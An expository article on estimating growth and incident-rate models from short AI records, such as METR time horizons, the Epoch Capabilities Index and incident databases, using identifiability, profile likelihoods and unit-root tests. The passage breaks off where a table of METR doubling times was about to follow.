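# Estimating models of AI capability growth and incident rates from short, changing records

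## What are forecasters trying to estimate, and how much data do they have?

A dynamic model is one or more equations that describe how a quantity changes over time. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) fit such models to scores of how capable AI systems were at successive dates, and to counts of harmful events in which AI systems played a part. Each equation contains unknown constants, called parameters, such as a growth rate or an accident rate. The forecaster estimates the parameters from past data and then runs the equation forward to a future date.

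Demographers and epidemiologists work in much the same way, but usually with longer records. The longest commonly used capability series begins in 2019, and a widely used incident series has thirteen yearly totals. AI systems have changed a great deal over both periods.

### Two simple models

The first model is exponential growth. Suppose H(t) is a capability measure at time t, H₀ its value at the start, and d its doubling time. Then

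H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

The model has two parameters, H₀ and d. If H₀ is 60 minutes, the measure reaches 480 minutes after a year when d is four months, but only about 197 minutes when d is seven months. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d, whose slope 1/d is the number of doublings per unit of time. Most work on capability trends therefore consists of fitting a line and assessing how well the data determine its slope.

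The second model, the Poisson process, describes events that occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. Its one parameter is the rate λ, the expected number of events per unit of exposure, where exposure means the amount of use during which an event could happen (miles driven, say, or conversations held). Over an exposure E the expected count is λE, and the probability of seeing exactly n events is

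P(n) = e^(−λE) (λE)^n / n!

At a rate of two collisions per million miles, the expected count over three million miles is six. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, here about 2.4, so a year with four or eight collisions would be unremarkable.

### The statistical vocabulary

One invented example can carry most of the terms. A fleet of driverless cars covers two million miles and has four collisions.

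The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data, seen as a function of the model's parameters. At a rate of two collisions per million miles, the probability of exactly four collisions in two million miles is 0.195. At one per million it is 0.090, and at four per million it is 0.057. The likelihood peaks at two per million, which is the natural estimate, but it falls fairly slowly on either side.

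A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if one collected the same amount of data again. For a Poisson rate it is roughly √n/E, which here is one collision per million miles, or half the estimate.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated data sets. The exact interval for the fleet runs from about 0.5 to 5.1 collisions per million miles. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies in that range. A statement of that sort requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the parameter before the data come in. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution afterwards, and a range that holds 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. For example, a forecaster might use an exponential prior with a mean of one collision per million miles. In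 its effect on the posterior, this prior is equivalent to one extra collision in one extra million miles. The posterior mean is then (4 + 1)/(2 + 1), or about 1.7, and the credible interval runs from 0.5 to 3.4. Its upper end is a third lower than the confidence interval's, entirely because of the prior.

A process is stationary if its average, growth rate and variability stay the same over time, and non-stationary if any of them changes. For example, a fleet's yearly collision count is stationary if it stays around six, but not if it rises from six to twelve to twenty-four. A steadily growing series can still have a stationary growth rate, as the exponential model assumes.

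### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, compiles the best-known record of AI capability. The record tracks time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI system itself works.

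To compute one, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. There are typically about four human attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's value instead. An AI system then attempts every task several times: six in the current procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, and about eight in the original one, by the account in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each system METR fits a logistic curve,

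log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and α and β are parameters of that system. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for instance, and t in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only about 26 minutes.

Each data point on the trend therefore plots one AI system's estimated horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian worked with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, in a record that ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR fits the trend line to fewer systems, using only those that were state of the art at release. When METR (2026) moved to the 228-task suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems, of which 11 counted as state of the art, and used older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5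 to extend the line back to 2019.

Each point is itself uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, a range of a little over two doublings. Long tasks are the weakest part of the data, because only 31 tasks in the suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just 5 of them. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

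On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest evaluations of public models. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human work week. That figure is second-hand and deserves some caution. Longer tasks extend the range of capability the record can measure, but they don't add release dates to it.

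The scale is also in some doubt. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On their reading, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

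### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the second capability record. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score computed from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI's *Overview* reported 41 of them. The index pools benchmarks because models soon reach the top of any single one, after which their scores on it no longer show which model is more capable.

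Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b [C_m − D_b]), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D the expected score is 50%. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by Bayesian methods, with wide, flat priors on capability and difficulty, and publishes a 90% credible interval for each model.

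The units of the index are a convention, because no amount of benchmark data can determine them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that every predicted score stays the same if the same amount is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is halved and every α is doubled. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to those two.

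Each data point on the ECI trend is again one model at its release date, and about two dozen models have set a new record since GPT-4 in March 2023. These add less information to METR's data than two dozen independent points would, because many of the same models appear in both records and the two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability score with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

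### Why thousands of runs yield a few dozen points

METR evaluates each system with about 1,000 runs, so a record of 26 systems contains roughly 26,000 attempts at tasks. Forecasters use those runs to estimate how capable each system is, then estimate the growth rate by comparing systems released at different dates. The precision of the growth rate therefore depends far more on the number of systems and the span of their release dates than on the number of runs.

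Repeated runs also provide less information than their number suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. After a system has failed a task five times, a sixth run adds little information. If the outcomes of six runs on one task have a correlation of 0.6, they provide as much information as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent runs. The 228 tasks also belong to 79 families of similar tasks, so METR gives large families less weight.

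Now suppose the runs were unlimited and the measurement of each system perfect. Some systems would still lie above the trend line and others below it, because developers differ in skill, budget and timing. If ω is the typical size of these departures and e the typical measurement error, both in doublings, the standard error of the slope is

√(ω² + e²) / √Σ(t_j − t̄)²,

where t_j is the release date of system j and t̄ the average date. Take 11 systems evenly spaced over two years, with ω and e both equal to half a doubling. The standard error is 0.34 doublings a year. Unlimited runs would bring e down to zero and the standard error to 0.24, and no further. For a true rate of three doublings a year, that leaves a 95% range of roughly 3.5 to 4.7 months for the doubling time. Going on for another two years at the same pace of releases, with no better measurement at all, would bring the standard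 error down to 0.13.

These figures are generous because they treat the systems as independent. Several points on METR's chart are successive versions from one developer, such as GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and probably share many of the causes that put the first of them above or below the trend line. The ECI's data points are related in the same way. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, yet their 95% confidence interval for the frontier's yearly growth still ran from 0.45 to 0.67 of their capability units.

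The benefit of waiting also depends on the growth rate staying constant while the record lengthens. That is far from certain, because METR's estimates of the doubling time range from about 196 days using data since 2019 to 89 days using data since 2024.

### The incident records

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue kept by human editors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's working definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Each data point is one incident, which the editors support with one or more published reports. The database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports in 2024, and about 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

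Incident counts depend partly on how editors define a single incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families over a long period. An editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family, which would make the count far larger.

Forecasters usually work with yearly totals. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) gives thirteen of them, for 2012 to 2024, and notes that the totals for past years can still change. The kinds of incidents being counted have also changed. In MIT's machine classification of the incident database, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022.

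The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second catalogue, the AI Incidents Monitor. Its software collects news articles and groups those that cover the same event, so each data point is one reported event. The monitor goes back to 2014 and has far more entries than the human-edited database. But both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover, so a surge of press interest in AI would raise both counts. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

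Unlike the two press-based catalogues, California's collision reports are required by law. Since 2014, companies testing autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads have had to tell the Department of Motor Vehicles about any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. Each collision is one data point, and the department had received several hundred reports by the end of 2024. Companies with testing permits have also filed yearly figures for the miles their vehicles drove autonomously. Forecasters need a measure of exposure like this to turn a count into a harm rate, and the press-based catalogues don't have one. However, the California reports cover only one technology in one state, and a handful of companies account for most of them.

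Each of the five records gives a forecaster either between a dozen and a few dozen points on a trend, or a larger number of events from a small part of AI use. This raises the questions of which parameters of a dynamic model forecasters can determine from such records, and what they do about the rest.

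## How can a parameter be identified in theory and still be impossible to estimate?

A forecaster may be unable to estimate a parameter for either of two reasons. Different values of the parameter may predict exactly the same data, so no record could distinguish them, however long. Or they may predict different data, but with differences too small to detect in the existing record. Systems biologists, who fit equations with many unknown constants to a few noisy measurements of living cells, have terms that distinguish these two problems.

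### Structural, practical and weak identification

Write p for a model's full list of parameters and y(p) for the noise-free data that the model predicts. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a parameter pᵢ structurally identifiable if

y(p) = y(p′) implies pᵢ = p′ᵢ.

A parameter is identified in theory if any two versions of the model that predict the same data at every moment also agree on that parameter's value. This depends only on the equations and on what the researcher chooses to measure, so they can check it before collecting any data.

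Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, give a simple example of a model whose parameters cannot all be identified. In θ₁e^(θ₂x + θ₃), adding one to θ₃ and dividing θ₁ by e leaves every prediction unchanged, so data can determine only the product θ₁e^(θ₃), not θ₁ and θ₃ separately. The arbitrary units of the Epoch Capabilities Index reflect the same problem. A milder problem occurs in the model e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t), which stays the same if the two rates swap places. Perfect data would reveal both rates but not which one is θ₁. Modellers call such parameters locally but not globally identifiable, and can usually solve the problem by requiring θ₁ to be the larger.

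Practical identifiability depends on the data in hand. The standard definition comes from Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if a single value maximizes the likelihood but the confidence interval built from the likelihood is unbounded in at least one direction. A bounded interval can still be too wide to be useful, so Preston and colleagues apply the looser test of whether the uncertainty is acceptably low for the purpose.

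In econometrics, a parameter is weakly identified if it is identified in theory but the data carry so little information about it that the usual standard errors and tests are misleading. Ratios are the classic case. Suppose a study estimates a as 1 and b as 0.1, each with a standard error of 0.1, and the parameter of interest is a/b. The estimate is 10, and the textbook formula gives it a standard error of about 10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −10 to 30. But the estimate of b is only one standard error from zero, so the true ratio could easily be in the thousands, and the textbook interval excludes such values without good reason.

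Systems biologists and econometricians describe closely related problems. Systems biologists look at the interval that one data set produces, while econometricians ask how estimates and tests would behave over many repeated data sets, and whether a nominal 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. An interval with no upper end is a strong sign of weak identification, but a weakly identified parameter can also have a bounded interval that is unreliable. Some biologists, including Preston and colleagues, also use "weakly identifiable" for any parameter that the data determine poorly.

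### Fisher information

Statisticians usually calculate a standard error from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. The flatter the peak, the more values explain the data almost as well as the best estimate, and the less precise that estimate is.

The driverless fleet with four collisions in two million miles shows the calculation. For n collisions over an exposure E, the log-likelihood of a rate λ is

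n ln λ − λE + constant.

For a fleet with n collisions in E million miles, the Poisson log-likelihood of the collision rate λ has second derivative −n/λ². At the peak, where λ = n/E, the curvature is E²/n. This curvature is the observed information, and one over its square root is √n/E, the standard error of the estimated rate. For a fleet with four collisions in two million miles, the information is 1. A fleet with 16 collisions in eight million miles would have the same estimated rate, but four times the information and half the standard error.

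For a model with several parameters, the Fisher information matrix measures the curvature of the log-likelihood in every direction. We calculate the standard errors from the inverse of this matrix. In a structural failure, the log-likelihood is completely flat in some direction, so the matrix has no inverse and we can't calculate the standard errors this way.

If a model is linear in its parameters and its noise is normally distributed, the log-likelihood is an exact parabola, so its curvature at the peak describes its shape everywhere. Most dynamic models are non-linear, and for them the curvature describes the shape only near the best estimate.

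### Reading a profile likelihood

A profile likelihood traces the shape further out. The calculation starts from a measure of misfit,

χ² = Σ [(observed − predicted) / σ]²,

where σ is the typical size of the measurement noise. For normally distributed noise, χ² equals −2 times the log-likelihood plus a constant, so the lowest misfit marks the highest likelihood.

The analyst picks one parameter and holds it at a chosen value, then refits all the others to make the misfit as small as possible, and records the result. Next comes a slightly different value of the chosen parameter and another complete refit. Plotting the recorded misfits against the chosen values gives the profile. Every value whose misfit lies within 3.84 of the minimum belongs to the 95% confidence interval. (The 3.84 is the value that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom stays below 95% of the time.)

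The profile of an identifiable parameter has one clear minimum and rises above the 3.84 line on both sides. In a structural failure the profile is flat, because the other parameters can compensate exactly for any change in the chosen one. In a practical failure the profile has a minimum and often rises steeply on one side, but it levels off below the line on the other, so the confidence interval is unbounded on that side.

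If the analyst varied one parameter and held the rest fixed, the fit would quickly get worse, and the parameter would look well determined even if adjusting the others could restore the fit. The profile accounts for this by refitting the other parameters at each value of the first.

Raue and colleagues tried the method on a model of how a hormone signal moves a protein called STAT into the cell nucleus. Four of the model's seven parameters had flat profiles and could not be recovered, because they depended on the absolute concentration of STAT, which the laboratory had measured only in arbitrary units. A fifth, the rate of import into the nucleus, had a lower limit of about 0.07 and no upper limit. The Fisher-information interval for the same rate ran from 0.07 to 1.4, which would have led most readers to think the rate was fairly well known.

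That discrepancy is their main argument against relying on Fisher information. At a well-defined minimum the curvature is greater than zero, so the standard error is always finite and the method can't detect an infinite interval. Wieland and colleagues also found that, in models from synthetic biology, some Fisher intervals were too wide and others too narrow. In one case the curvature at the best estimate was so slight that the method wrongly suggested a structural failure, although the profile had an upper or lower limit. They also point out that a Fisher interval changes if the analyst works with the logarithm of a parameter, whereas a profile interval doesn't.

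### A ceiling above exponential growth

The logistic curve is probably the most important example for forecasters. It describes a quantity that starts at x₀, grows at first at the rate r, and slows down as it nears a ceiling K:

x(t) = x₀e^(rt) / (1 + x₀(e^(rt) − 1)/K).

The numerator is plain exponential growth. Taking logarithms, the logistic curve lies below the exponential by

ln(1 + x₀(e^(rt) − 1)/K).

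If x₀ is small and the exponential has reached a tenth of the ceiling, this gap is about ln 1.1, or 0.095.

K is structurally identifiable. Three exact observations at equal intervals would be enough to calculate it, even early on, because three points determine the curve along which 1/x(t) approaches 1/K. But if the observations have noise of 0.3 in logarithms, so that a typical one is off by about a third, the gap of 0.095 is less than a third of the noise in a single observation.

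Refitting the exponential hides most of the remaining difference between it and a curve with a ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every six months at first, and has a ceiling of 640. A forecaster observes it every quarter for three years, which gives 13 observations. By the end, an exponential with no ceiling has reached 64, and the largest gap between the natural logarithms of the two curves is 0.094. Changing r slightly, so that the exponential's doubling time is about 2% longer, and adjusting its starting point x₀ reduces the largest gap to 0.030.

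As K goes to infinity, the logistic curve becomes an exponential, so for large K the profile levels off at the misfit of the best-fitting exponential. The table shows how far that misfit exceeds the minimum, ignoring the random scatter of any particular data set.

| Length of record | Observations | Level reached, as a share of the ceiling | Extra misfit with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 13 | 9% | 0.02 |
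| 4 years | 17 | 29% | 0.5 |
| 5 years | 21 | 62% | 5.2 |

The interval for K has an upper end only when the last column exceeds 3.84. After three years the value is far below that. Random scatter alone typically changes a comparison of this kind by about 1, so almost every three-year record would be compatible with no ceiling. The interval does have a lower end, because the ceiling can't be far below values that the forecaster has already observed. The typical record gives an upper limit only once the quantity has passed half the ceiling and growth has visibly slowed. Even after five years, noise would leave the interval without an upper end in roughly a third of records.

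More data would solve this problem, but extending the record helps much more than sampling it more often. Within the original three years, the forecaster would need about 2,000 observations instead of 13. Eight more quarterly observations from the next two years would be enough. Anyone who fits an S-shaped curve to a capability record that is still rising exponentially has the same problem.

The interval calculated from Fisher information depends heavily on whether the forecaster works with K or ln K. At the true values, the standard error of ln K is about 6.3. The 95% interval ends at about 8,500 if the forecaster works with K, and at about 145 million with ln K. The profile interval has no upper end either way. K is hard to estimate because it enters the curve only through 1/K, so once K is large, doubling it changes the curve very little. Preston and colleagues illustrate the same problem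 with 1 + 1/θ, which responds strongly to θ when θ is small and hardly at all when it is large. They add that an undetermined parameter may do no harm while a model describes the data in hand, but may become critical when someone uses the model to predict outside those data. In the example, the curves with and without a ceiling differ by less than a tenth after three years, but after six years they reach about 550 and 4,100 respectively.

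A forecaster who can't wait for more data can use the other remedy that Wieland and colleagues recommend, a simpler model. Dropping the ceiling K and fitting an exponential would leave two well-determined parameters. This is a sensible way to describe the first three years, but the precision comes from assuming that there is no ceiling, which the data haven't shown. A Bayesian prior on K carries a similar danger, because it can produce a narrow range for the ceiling that comes almost entirely from the prior.

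### The case for Fisher information, and an influenza season

Profile likelihoods can take a long time to compute for large models, because every point on every profile requires refitting the whole model. Wang and Hao (2025), in *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models*, consider the method infeasible for models such as a 48-parameter model of the cell cycle, and they defend a criterion based on Fisher information instead.

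They instead call a model's parameters practically identifiable if a disturbance of size ε in the measurements moves their fitted values by less than Cε, for some constant C. They then prove that this is true exactly when the Fisher information matrix has an inverse, which a computer can check quickly.

The theorem doesn't really resolve the objection Raue and colleagues raised, because the definition puts no limit on C. In the logistic example the matrix has an inverse, so the ceiling counts as practically identifiable, even though ordinary noise could move its estimate by many orders of magnitude. In their applications, Wang and Hao deal with this by treating very small eigenvalues of the matrix (its curvature along particular directions) as zero. They choose a cut-off for each problem, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶. That choice determines how much information is enough, whereas a profile uses a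 stated confidence level to determine this. Their test is a sensible quick screen for a model with dozens of parameters. For a trend model with three or four, a profile takes little effort and answers the question a forecaster actually has.

Wang and Hao also fitted the standard SEIR model to real data on influenza A in the United States in the 2004–05 season. In this model, people move from susceptible to exposed, then infectious, then recovered. Its three parameters are the rates of transmission, incubation and recovery. The data could determine only two of them, and the incubation rate was the least well determined. Uncertainty about the predicted number of infections was greatest at the beginning of the outbreak and at its peak, the two periods a health planner would most like to know about.

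They had data from the whole season, including the peak. A forecaster in the first few weeks would have had only the rising part of the curve and would presumably have done worse. In simulated outbreaks, only two of the three parameters were again identifiable from counts of infectious people alone. Adding counts of either exposed or susceptible people made it possible to recover all three.

### Does an AI agent's risk of failure fall during a task?

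Researchers could eventually estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve by waiting for more data. In AI evaluation, more data of the usual sort would never let them estimate the parameter that describes how the risk of failure changes during a task for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human would take. The probability of success on a task of length t would then be 2^(−t/h), where h, the 50% time horizon, acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success, and the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio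 of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. A constant risk of failure would make sense if a task consists of many small steps and failing at any one of them ruins the whole task.

Statisticians call the risk of failing at a given moment, for something that hasn't failed yet, the hazard. Gus Hamilton later fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t and s sets the time scale. Read as a description of a single task, the curve has a hazard that falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ equals 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI system, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. These results persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard in February 2026. He also noted that the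 Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's logistic curve while giving a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. That second problem is a practical failure, and a very large number of attempts at short tasks could resolve it.

It is harder to tell whether the hazard falls, because METR's tasks differ from one another. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but the half-life is one hour for half of the tasks and ten hours for the rest. The success rate on one-hour tasks is then 72%, so the first hour seems to carry a 28% risk of failure. The success rates on five-hour and six-hour tasks imply a risk of only 8.5% in the sixth hour. The hazard appears to fall steeply, though it is constant within every task, because the difficult tasks account for most of the early failures and the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones.

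Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026 Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved how far it extends. METR's logistic curve can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b describes how steeply success declines with length. Zhao supposes that each task has its own difficulty Z, and that an agent succeeds on it with probability

exp(−Z(t/s)^k).

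Here k corresponds to κ within a single task, so the hazard rises when k is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. The observed curve is the average of this expression over all tasks of a given length. Zhao shows that for every k that is at least b, and for no smaller k, some distribution of difficulty reproduces the observed curve exactly.

If b is below 1, then falling, constant and rising hazards are all compatible with the same curve. b is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, which puts b between about 0.77 and 1. Hamilton's fits have the same limit, since a Weibull estimate of 0.6 means only that k is at least 0.6.

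A profile likelihood for k would be flat from b upwards. METR could run each agent once on each of ten thousand more tasks and learn b to several decimal places without learning anything more about whether k is above or below 1. Raue and colleagues give the general rule that making existing measurements more precise can't resolve a structural failure, and only a new kind of measurement can. In a simulation of their cell model, adding a single hypothetical measurement of absolute concentration, accurate to 10%, and one other ratio removed all four structural failures, though one of the four parameters remained practically non-identifiable.

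### What repeated runs add

For AI agents, running the same task more than once can supply the missing information. If two runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). The factor of 2 has the same effect as making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/k). Zhao therefore obtains

probability that both runs succeed = S(2^(1/k) × t).

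With a constant hazard (k = 1), an agent would succeed twice in a row on 30-minute tasks as often as it succeeds once on 60-minute tasks. The matching length is only 42 minutes if k is 2, and 71 minutes if k is 0.8. The horizontal distance between the one-run and two-run success curves, measured in doublings of task length, is 1/k. Changing k has only a modest effect on the success rate. For b = 0.8 and tasks at the 50% horizon, two runs would both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2.

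This result depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. The runs of a task must be independent once its difficulty is given. For example, if runs launched together share a fault in the computing equipment, their outcomes will agree too often and the hazard will seem to rise when it doesn't. In one of Zhao's calculations, a correlation of 0.1 between runs lowered the estimate of 1/k to 0.37, when the true value was 0.5. The mix of difficulties must also be the same at every task length, and evaluators must not have chosen which tasks to repeat in a way that distorts that mix. Random errors in the recorded human times instead make the estimate of 1/k too large.

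The Weibull form is less essential. Zhao proves that the distance between the curves is at least one doubling for any hazard whose average never increases as a task goes on. A distance reliably below one doubling is therefore evidence against a falling or constant hazard, although Zhao's method of estimating the distance still assumes that the single-run curve is logistic.

METR had already been collecting repeated runs, but its published curves averaged them. Zhao reanalysed two public releases, one with 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs and the other with 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. In more than 600 combinations of AI system and method of analysis, no 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore don't support the claim that hazards decline, but they aren't evidence against it either, because wide intervals could easily miss a modest decline.

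Zhao found some evidence of the opposite for the most capable systems, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. To reduce the problem of correlated runs, Zhao compared only runs from batches launched at least an hour apart. In the older release, all five such systems had intervals entirely below 1. GPT-5, for instance, had an estimate of 0.30 and an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. In the newer release, this comparison was possible for only five systems, three of which had intervals below 1.

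The newer result depends on which tasks are included. With all pairs of runs included, nine of the ten capable systems had intervals below 1, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with human professionals, or only those with estimated times. Zhao could not establish why. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests. Zhao is the sole author and reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. Readers can check the central identity in a line of algebra, but the data analysis would benefit from independent replication.

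Even a secure finding that k exceeds 1 would not establish that risk rises as an agent works. That interpretation assumes that a 30-minute task resembles the first 30 minutes of a longer one. If long tasks are instead harder in kind, with difficulty rising faster than the time they take a person, k could exceed 1 without any rise in risk during a task. METR's runs never include the same task at two lengths, so repeating them can't separate these explanations. Zhao suggests cutting long tasks into nested pieces, such as the first 10, 20 and 40 minutes, and having agents attempt each piece several times.

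## Why does a changing process make a short record worth even less?

The standard errors so far assume that capability grows along a fixed line and that researchers measure it the same way throughout. For 11 systems over two years, those assumptions gave a standard error of 0.34 doublings a year, which fell to 0.13 when the record was twice as long. A real record gains precision more slowly if good and bad years have lasting effects, if the growth rate shifts, or if its keepers change how they score the systems.

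### When shocks last

Suppose a developer finds a training method that makes its next model much better than the trend predicted. If later models build on that one, the gain stays in the record for good. The simplest model of this is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of capability, then

y(t + 1) − y(t) = μ + ε,

where the drift μ is the average growth per year and ε is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Over T years, the total growth is μT plus the sum of T shocks, and that sum has a standard deviation of σ√T. The natural estimate of the drift is total growth divided by T, so its standard error is

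σ√T / T = σ/√T.

The number of observations doesn't appear in this formula. Growth from January to June plus growth from June to December equals growth from January to December, whatever the June value was. The drift estimate therefore depends only on the first and last points, though the intermediate points help a forecaster estimate σ.

If σ = 0.5, a typical yearly shock multiplies or divides capability by about 1.65. Three years of data then give a standard error of 0.29 log units on the yearly growth rate, and halving that error requires twelve years of data. For a true doubling time of 131 days, or growth of 1.93 log units a year, the 95% range is about 101 to 185 days after three years and still 114 to 154 days after twelve.

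More observations do help if the trend is fixed and the departures from it are independent, as in the calculation for 11 systems, because the departures average out. For n models spaced evenly over T years, the formula used there reduces to roughly σ√12 / (T√n). The table uses σ = 0.5 in both cases, although in the fixed-trend case σ measures each model's scatter around the line.

| Years covered | Number of models | Standard error, fixed trend | Standard error, random walk |
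|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 48 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Fitting a straight line to a random walk is risky because the software reports a standard error that is correct only for the fixed trend. With σ = 0.5 and three years of data, the fitted slope would typically miss the true drift by about 0.31, whether there were 12 models or 48. Testing 48 models instead of 12 would lower the reported standard error from about 0.08 to about 0.04, making the forecaster more confident in an estimate that is no more accurate.

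Capability records almost certainly contain both kinds of departure. Measurement error in one model's score doesn't carry over to the next model, but a better training method does. Testing more models a year reduces the error that comes from measurement but not the error that comes from changes in training methods.

### Why a short record can't settle the matter

Statisticians combine the two cases in an autoregressive model. If u(t) is the departure from the trend at time t, then

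u(t) = φu(t − 1) + ε.

Departures are independent when φ = 0 and permanent when φ = 1, a case known as a unit root. When φ is between 0 and 1, they fade. If φ is 0.8 per quarter, half of a shock is gone after about nine months.

The usual least-squares estimate of φ is too low in short series. When the forecaster also has to estimate the average level, the bias is approximately −(1 + 3φ)/n for n observations. When the forecaster has to estimate a linear trend as well, it is approximately

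−(2 + 4φ)/n.

With φ = 0.8 and 25 quarterly observations, which cover six years, the bias is about −0.21, so the average estimate of φ is 0.59. Shocks would seem to lose half their size in 1.3 quarters instead of 3.1. This happens because a long run of good results pulls the fitted line upwards, so the later points look closer to the trend than they really are. The error favours the fixed-trend model, which has smaller standard errors.

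The Dickey–Fuller test, the best-known test for a unit root, allows for this bias. Its statistic is the estimate of φ minus 1, divided by the estimate's standard error. With 25 observations and a fitted trend, an analyst rejects the unit root at the 5% level if the statistic is below about −3.6. The statistic is typically near −2.2 for a true random walk and near −2.5 for a series with φ = 0.8. The test therefore has low power when φ = 0.8, failing to reject the unit root roughly nine times in ten.

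Recording the same six years monthly would triple the number of observations but wouldn't help much, because a quarterly φ of 0.8 corresponds to a monthly φ of 0.93, which is harder to distinguish from 1. The capability records cover less than six years of frequent releases, and their trend lines use only models that set a new record, which appear at irregular intervals. A forecaster who fits a straight line to these records should therefore treat the reported standard error as a minimum.

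### Where to start the trend line

A random walk has a constant drift, but the average growth rate may also shift at some date, called a changepoint. Data from before that date are then a poor guide to the current rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates, on both its original suite of tasks and the larger one that replaced it. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR published them for these comparisons.

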